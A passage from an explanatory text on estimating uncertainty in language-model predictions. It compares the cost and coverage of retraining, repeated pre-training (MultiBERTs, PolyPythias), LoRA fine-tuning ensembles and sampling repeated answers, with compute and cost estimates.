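Uneven coverage has also prompted adaptive versions. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) argue in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single cutoff can give too little coverage for hard prompts and too much for easy ones, so they make the cutoff depend on features of the prompt. They prove a form of conditional coverage, but by the impossibility result, it cannot hold for every prompt without further assumptions.

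### Uncertainty about the model itself

Even a valid conformal interval gives little information about how much the predictions would change if the model were retrained. In the flat-price example, data variability and training randomness together give the predictions a standard deviation of 5,000 euros. If the outcome noise is normal with a standard deviation of 25,000 euros, the 90% margin is about 42,000 euros. Doubling the predictions' standard deviation to 10,000 euros would raise the margin only to about 44,000 euros.

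Split conformal prediction treats the trained model as fixed, so two training runs could give different predictions for the same flat and both produce valid intervals. The jackknife+ retrains the model, but each run leaves out only one example, and the interval combines the resulting changes in the prediction with the much larger errors in predicting individual prices.

Without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing an interval for the average price of similar flats faces the same obstacle as guaranteeing coverage at every input. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs of similar impossibility results for the mean or median outcome at a given input.

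## What resampling would cost for large pre-trained models and what is done instead

A conformal interval doesn't show how much a model would change if it were trained again. Measuring this directly requires repeating the training, which is very expensive for a large language model. Most of the expense is in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers therefore repeat something smaller, such as pre-training a small model, fine-tuning a large one, or generating an answer to a question. Each captures a different part of the uncertainty.

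### The cost of refitting

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Two of them make the prediction, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four compute the gradients. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs about

6 × N × D operations

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training it on 50 resamples with four random starts each takes 200 runs, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

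Claude models are much larger. Most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

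A full bootstrap of the 7-billion-parameter model would take about a sixth of the computation needed to train one model at the 10²⁶-operation level. To convert operations into money, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for 2 dollars an hour.

| Training runs | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 dollars | 140 million dollars |
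| 6 (original and five resamples) | 700,000 dollars | 830 million dollars |
| 200 (grid) | 23 million dollars | 28 billion dollars |

These prices leave out staff, failed runs and the experiments that come before a final run. Anthropic spent almost 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, or about 40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the assumed prices, the grid would cost about eight months of that spending. Five extra runs would cost about six days of it, and with the cheap bootstrap they would give intervals only about 25% wider on average than a known standard error would. The largest companies could therefore afford a few refits, though each one takes computing power away from building the next model.

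### What a resample of the training text would be

Resampling also raises a statistical problem. A resample of 2 trillion tokens would contain only about 1.26 trillion tokens of distinct text, with many texts appearing twice or more. If the original model was trained on most texts only once, the refitted models would be trained on less varied text and would probably be worse. A company with more text than it uses could avoid this by drawing a fresh sample for each run.

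The texts are also not independent. Web pages contain text copied from one another, and thousands of pages on one site may come from the same template. Redrawing single pages would therefore understate data variability, just as redrawing single questions does for a benchmark with grouped questions. Redrawing whole sites would be safer, but some sites are so large that leaving one out could noticeably change what the model learns.

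Outsiders usually cannot try any of this because they do not have the training data. Companies tend to keep even the amount of computation secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. A model's finished parameters do not help, since a refit starts from the data. Google researchers could not get the exact data set used for BERT, one of the most widely used language models, which the company had released in 2018. To repeat its pre-training in *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) used a newer data set collected in the same way.

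### Repeated pre-training of small models

Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run took four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. The original BERT mostly scored within the range of the 25 copies. It did better than all of them on one task and worse on another, possibly because its data and training settings were different.

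*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later extended Pythia, a public family of language models trained on a public collection of English text. It added nine training runs at each of five model sizes, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. It also describes ten models with 7 billion parameters that other researchers trained in 2024 from different random starts but did not release.

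| Set of models | Runs | Parameters | Tokens per run | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 110 million | 260 billion | 4 × 10²¹ |
| PolyPythias | 50 | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 7-billion-parameter set | 10 | 7 billion | 210 billion | 8.8 × 10²² |

By the formula above, the 50 PolyPythias runs together took about a seventh as much computation as training one 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The ten larger models together took about as much as that single model, because each was trained on only about a tenth as much text.

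None of these projects resampled the training text. The runs used the same text in a different order, so the differences between them reflect training randomness but not data variability. Earlier results for image and text classifiers suggest that data variability may be the smaller of the two, but those classifiers learned from labelled examples, and the ratio could be quite different for pre-training.

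### How much the runs differ

The spread between runs depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Sellam and colleagues tested their models on 720 sentences about people in 60 occupations, where the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points across the pre-training runs. Their gender-bias score, the correlation between the model's errors for each occupation and the actual share of women in it, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a range of 0.6 over 25 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15.

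A researcher with only one copy of BERT could therefore have reported almost no bias or a strong one. Sellam and colleagues describe a single model that scores 0.35, then 0.25 after a correction. A new model trained with the correction from the start scores 0.30. With this much variation between runs, the three scores do not show which version of the correction works better.

To handle such cases, Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the models and the test questions:

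1. Draw 25 of the 25 models at random, with replacement.
2. Separately draw as many test questions as there are in the test, with replacement.
3. Average the results of the drawn models on the drawn questions.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the averages.

The method requires no training beyond the original 25 runs and gives an interval for the average score of the training procedure. This interval narrows as the number of runs grows, so it is too narrow for the score of any single model. The proof that the method works requires large numbers of both models and questions. With three training runs, the method would have the same trouble as a bootstrap of three groups of questions.

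One comparison shows the effect of resampling only one of the two. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias by swapping pronouns in the training text. The first continued the pre-training of each existing model for another 50,000 steps, and the second trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. The models trained from scratch had a lower average bias score, 0.19 compared with 0.26.

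| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value | Implied standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Both | 0.132 | 0.057 |

The last column assumes that the bootstrap results are normally distributed. Resampling only the models makes the difference look convincing, but with both sources of variation included, the difference could easily be due to chance.

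Comparing each model with its own altered version is more efficient. Continuing the pre-training reduced the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001, even though the two sets of scores overlapped. The continuations took 1.25 million steps in total, fewer than the 2 million of one full pre-training run. Producing a set of repeated runs takes a lot of computation, but once the set is public, other researchers can use it to test later changes with little computation.

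### Stable scores, unstable answers

Average accuracy in PolyPythias was generally consistent between runs, but the individual answers were not. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ between runs was about 0.5. With four options per question, each chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs agree on about 62% of questions. On the other 38%, the answer depends on the random start and the order of the data. The error bar on a benchmark score is therefore a poor measure of how certain any one answer is.

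Models can also agree strongly while performing poorly. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training, when the models had just begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models initially settled on the same wrong answers.

Averaging over several benchmarks removes less of the training randomness than it would if the benchmarks varied independently, because a run that does badly on one benchmark tends to do badly on the others too. van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on four benchmarks so that each had a variance of 1 across the ten runs of a given model size, and averaged the four. If the benchmarks were independent, this average would have a variance of 0.25. The actual variance was between 0.58 and 0.84 for the four smaller sizes, which implies correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 between benchmarks.

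At the largest size, 410 million parameters, the variance of the average was 0.98, so the benchmarks rose and fell almost perfectly together. This happened because in two of the ten runs the training loss suddenly jumped and accuracy dropped. None of the 40 smaller models had this problem. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%. If the true rate is 20%, someone who trains only three models has about a 50% chance of seeing no failures, and would then report a spread that is far too small.

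Repeated runs are more convincing as a check on whether an effect occurs at all. Dahiya and Blondin looked for an early phase in which language models prefer the wrong name in nine PolyPythias runs with 160 million parameters. It appeared in all nine, with an average accuracy of 28% at the lowest point, compared with 50% for guessing. With only nine runs, the effect could still be missing in up to 28% of runs at the 95% confidence level.

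### Predicting the spread of large models from small ones

Developers routinely use small models to forecast the average performance of large ones. Kaplan says pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. Forecasting the spread between runs is harder, because measuring it at even one model size takes several runs.

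Suppose the standard deviation between runs follows an exact power law in the number of parameters, and a researcher estimates the standard deviation from ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. If the results are normally distributed, each estimate has a random error of about 25%. Extrapolating the fitted power law to 7 billion parameters gives a standard deviation that is uncertain by a factor of 2.4 in either direction, at 95% confidence. For a trillion parameters, the factor is nearly 6. A 95% interval based on such an extrapolation could easily be half as wide as it should be, which would reduce its coverage to 67%.

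PolyPythias offers evidence that small models predict large ones, but mostly for quantities other than the spread between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much linguistic information the models' internal representations contained at different points in training, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes. These correlations compare whole training histories, which would look similar even if the final spread between runs differed greatly between sizes, because all the models start out random and learn the same things in about the same order.

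In another, more relevant test, the researchers summarised each training run as a sequence of five states, based on statistics of the parameters such as their average size. They learned the states from small models, then assigned each checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter models to one of these states. The time the large models spent in each state explained 96% to 97% of the variation in their final scores, but 18% when the states came from the smallest model.

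That result is weaker than it looks. With ten runs and four freely varying counts, a regression explains 44% of the variation on average even if the counts are pure noise, and most of the remaining variation came from the two failed runs. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction, so it could not save much computation. Researchers can use it to recognise a large run that has gone wrong, but not to estimate how often large runs will go wrong.

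Small models have other limits as stand-ins for large ones. On four harder benchmarks, every PolyPythias model did no better than chance. Accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions varies by about 1.4 points between models that guess, regardless of training, so this variation can't show how much results would vary between models that can answer the questions. The accuracy of all but the largest PolyPythias models also fell later in training, which van der Wal and colleagues link to the small size of the models' internal representations.

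Large models are also trained further after pre-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Later training, particularly reinforcement learning, can therefore change a model's abilities without changing its pre-training loss. It may also add randomness that repeated pre-training runs would not measure.

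The available figures show no steady trend with model size. The three runs with 3 billion parameters mentioned earlier differed by only 0.5 points, less than one would expect from the failures at 410 million parameters. But three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures, and the two projects used different data and benchmarks. Companies may also restart a run when its loss jumps, which would make released models vary less than unattended runs.

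Small models could at least show how data variability compares with training randomness. One PolyPythias run with 410 million parameters takes 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1,000 dollars at the prices assumed above. A grid of 200 such runs with resampled text would cost about 200,000 dollars, less than two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. It would directly measure data variability, which the existing sets of runs leave out.

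### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Most people who adapt a language model start from one that someone else has pre-trained. Because fine-tuning uses much less data than pre-training, they can repeat it many times, with a new random start and a new resample of the fine-tuning examples for each run.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it practical to keep many fine-tuned versions. It leaves the pre-trained weights W of a layer unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices:

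new weights = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B might be 4,096 × 8 and A might be 8 × 4,096. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at 0 and A at random values, so every version starts with the same predictions as the original model. In the network with 60 such layers discussed earlier, each version adds about 4 million weights to the billion that all versions share. At two bytes per weight, an ensemble of 20 versions adds about 160 megabytes to the original 2 gigabytes.

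The savings in computation come mainly from the small amount of data. LoRA also does not need gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces the operations per parameter per token from about six to four. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of fine-tuning data, one version takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 12 minutes on the assumed chip. A full grid of 200 versions would cost around 80 dollars, less than a thousandth of the cost of pre-training the model once. Running the ensemble takes more computation than running one model because each version must process every new input separately.

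The statistical problems of large models remain. As in the earlier model y = a·b·x, the individual weights have no classical standard errors, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. There are also only 5,000 fine-tuning examples for 4 million adjustable weights, so the spread between versions isn't guaranteed to match the spread that new data would cause.

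Fine-tuning results can vary widely even on the same data, as the three runs on reasoning in Greek showed. An ensemble shows this instability because it includes more than one run.

### Errors that all fine-tuned versions share

All versions in such an ensemble start from the same pre-trained model, so they can share its errors. Suppose the model learned from old texts that flats in some neighbourhood are cheap, and the fine-tuning data contain no sales from there. Twenty fine-tuned versions might all price a flat there about 30,000 euros too low, with a standard deviation of only 5,000 euros. A 95% interval of plus or minus 9,800 euros would almost always miss the true average price. Resampling the fine-tuning data could not reveal the error, because no resample would contain a sale from that neighbourhood.

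The 25 copies of BERT provide evidence on how large the shared part can be. For the test of gender bias, Sellam and colleagues kept each copy fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it five times, with different random starts. They found that the classifiers caused some of the variation in the bias score, but that the pre-training run also contributed a large amount. Someone who retrained only the classifier on one copy of BERT would have missed the variation from pre-training.

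The total variance is the sum of the variance between pre-trained models and the variance between fine-tuned versions of one model. If the standard deviation between pre-trained models is twice that between fine-tuned versions, a nominal 95% interval based only on fine-tuned versions covers the average over pre-training runs about 62% of the time. Averaging more fine-tuned versions makes the prediction steadier but does not reduce the variance between pre-trained models.

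Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. A company that will use the same pre-trained model for years may only want to know how much its own fine-tuning data affect the results. The pre-trained model is then a fixed part of the procedure, and a resampled ensemble measures that effect. But if the company wants an interval that contains the true price, the error that all the ensemble members share from the pre-trained model is a bias, and the company can detect it only with labelled examples from the cases where it occurs.

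### Asking one model repeatedly

The method that takes the least computation requires no training. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Lin and colleagues describe methods that generate several answers and measure how well they agree. If 19 of 20 answers are the same, the user treats that answer as fairly certain.

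For a model with 7 billion parameters, generating 20 answers of 500 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, because each token requires two operations per parameter. Pre-training the model once takes 600 million times as many. Generating several answers also works for models whose parameters are secret, since the user needs only the answers.

The main technical difficulty is deciding when two answers are the same. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" 40% of the time, "It is Paris" 30% of the time, "The capital is Paris" 20% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are, is 1.28 for these four answers. Grouping the three correct ones lowers it to 0.33. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty over meanings so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty, though another program has to judge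 which answers mean the same thing.

Sampling more answers from one model gives a more precise estimate of how often that model would give each answer, but no information about what a retrained model would answer. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it 20 times out of 20. The PolyPythias results suggest that another pre-training run could often have produced a different answer, but someone who has only one of the models can't observe that variation.

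The amount of variation also depends on the temperature setting. If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two random draws agree 46% of the time. Halving the temperature raises this to 65%, and at a temperature of 0 the model always gives its most likely answer. Changing the temperature does not change the training data or parameters, so the uncertainty about them stays the same.

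Repeated answers can overstate uncertainty too. A model asked to name a fruit will give many different answers, all of them correct. This variation is more like outcome noise than doubt about the model. Agreement between answers can still help flag those that may be wrong, and Lin and colleagues list detecting made-up statements as one application. Flagging only requires a signal that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is a weaker requirement than an error bar of the right width.

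Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Lin and colleagues tested this with language models that work in several steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run.

Accurate confidence at each step is not enough to calculate the chance that the whole run succeeds. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, all ten are right about 60% of the time when errors are independent, but 95% of the time when errors always occur together. Lin and colleagues found that errors in the same run were related, so multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer. A task may also fail because a website or another tool returns bad information, which no measurement of the model alone can predict.

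### Methods compared by cost and coverage

The operations below are for a model with 7 billion parameters, pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, unless the table specifies a smaller one. Fine-tuning uses 10 million tokens, and each answer is 500 tokens long.

| Method | Training runs | Operations | Source of uncertainty covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of resamples and random starts | 200 full | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Data variability and training randomness, separately |
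| Cheap bootstrap with five resamples | 6 full | 5.0 × 10²³ | Both combined, if corrected for random training |
| The same grid with 410 million parameters and 300 billion tokens | 200 small | 1.5 × 10²³ | Both, but only for the small model |
| Repeated pre-training with 410 million parameters and 300 billion tokens | 10 small | 7.4 × 10²¹ | Training randomness of the small model |
| LoRA fine-tuning on resampled data | 200 fine-tuning runs | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | Fine-tuning data and randomness, for one pre-trained model |
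| Twenty answers to one question | None | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Random choice of words by one finished model |
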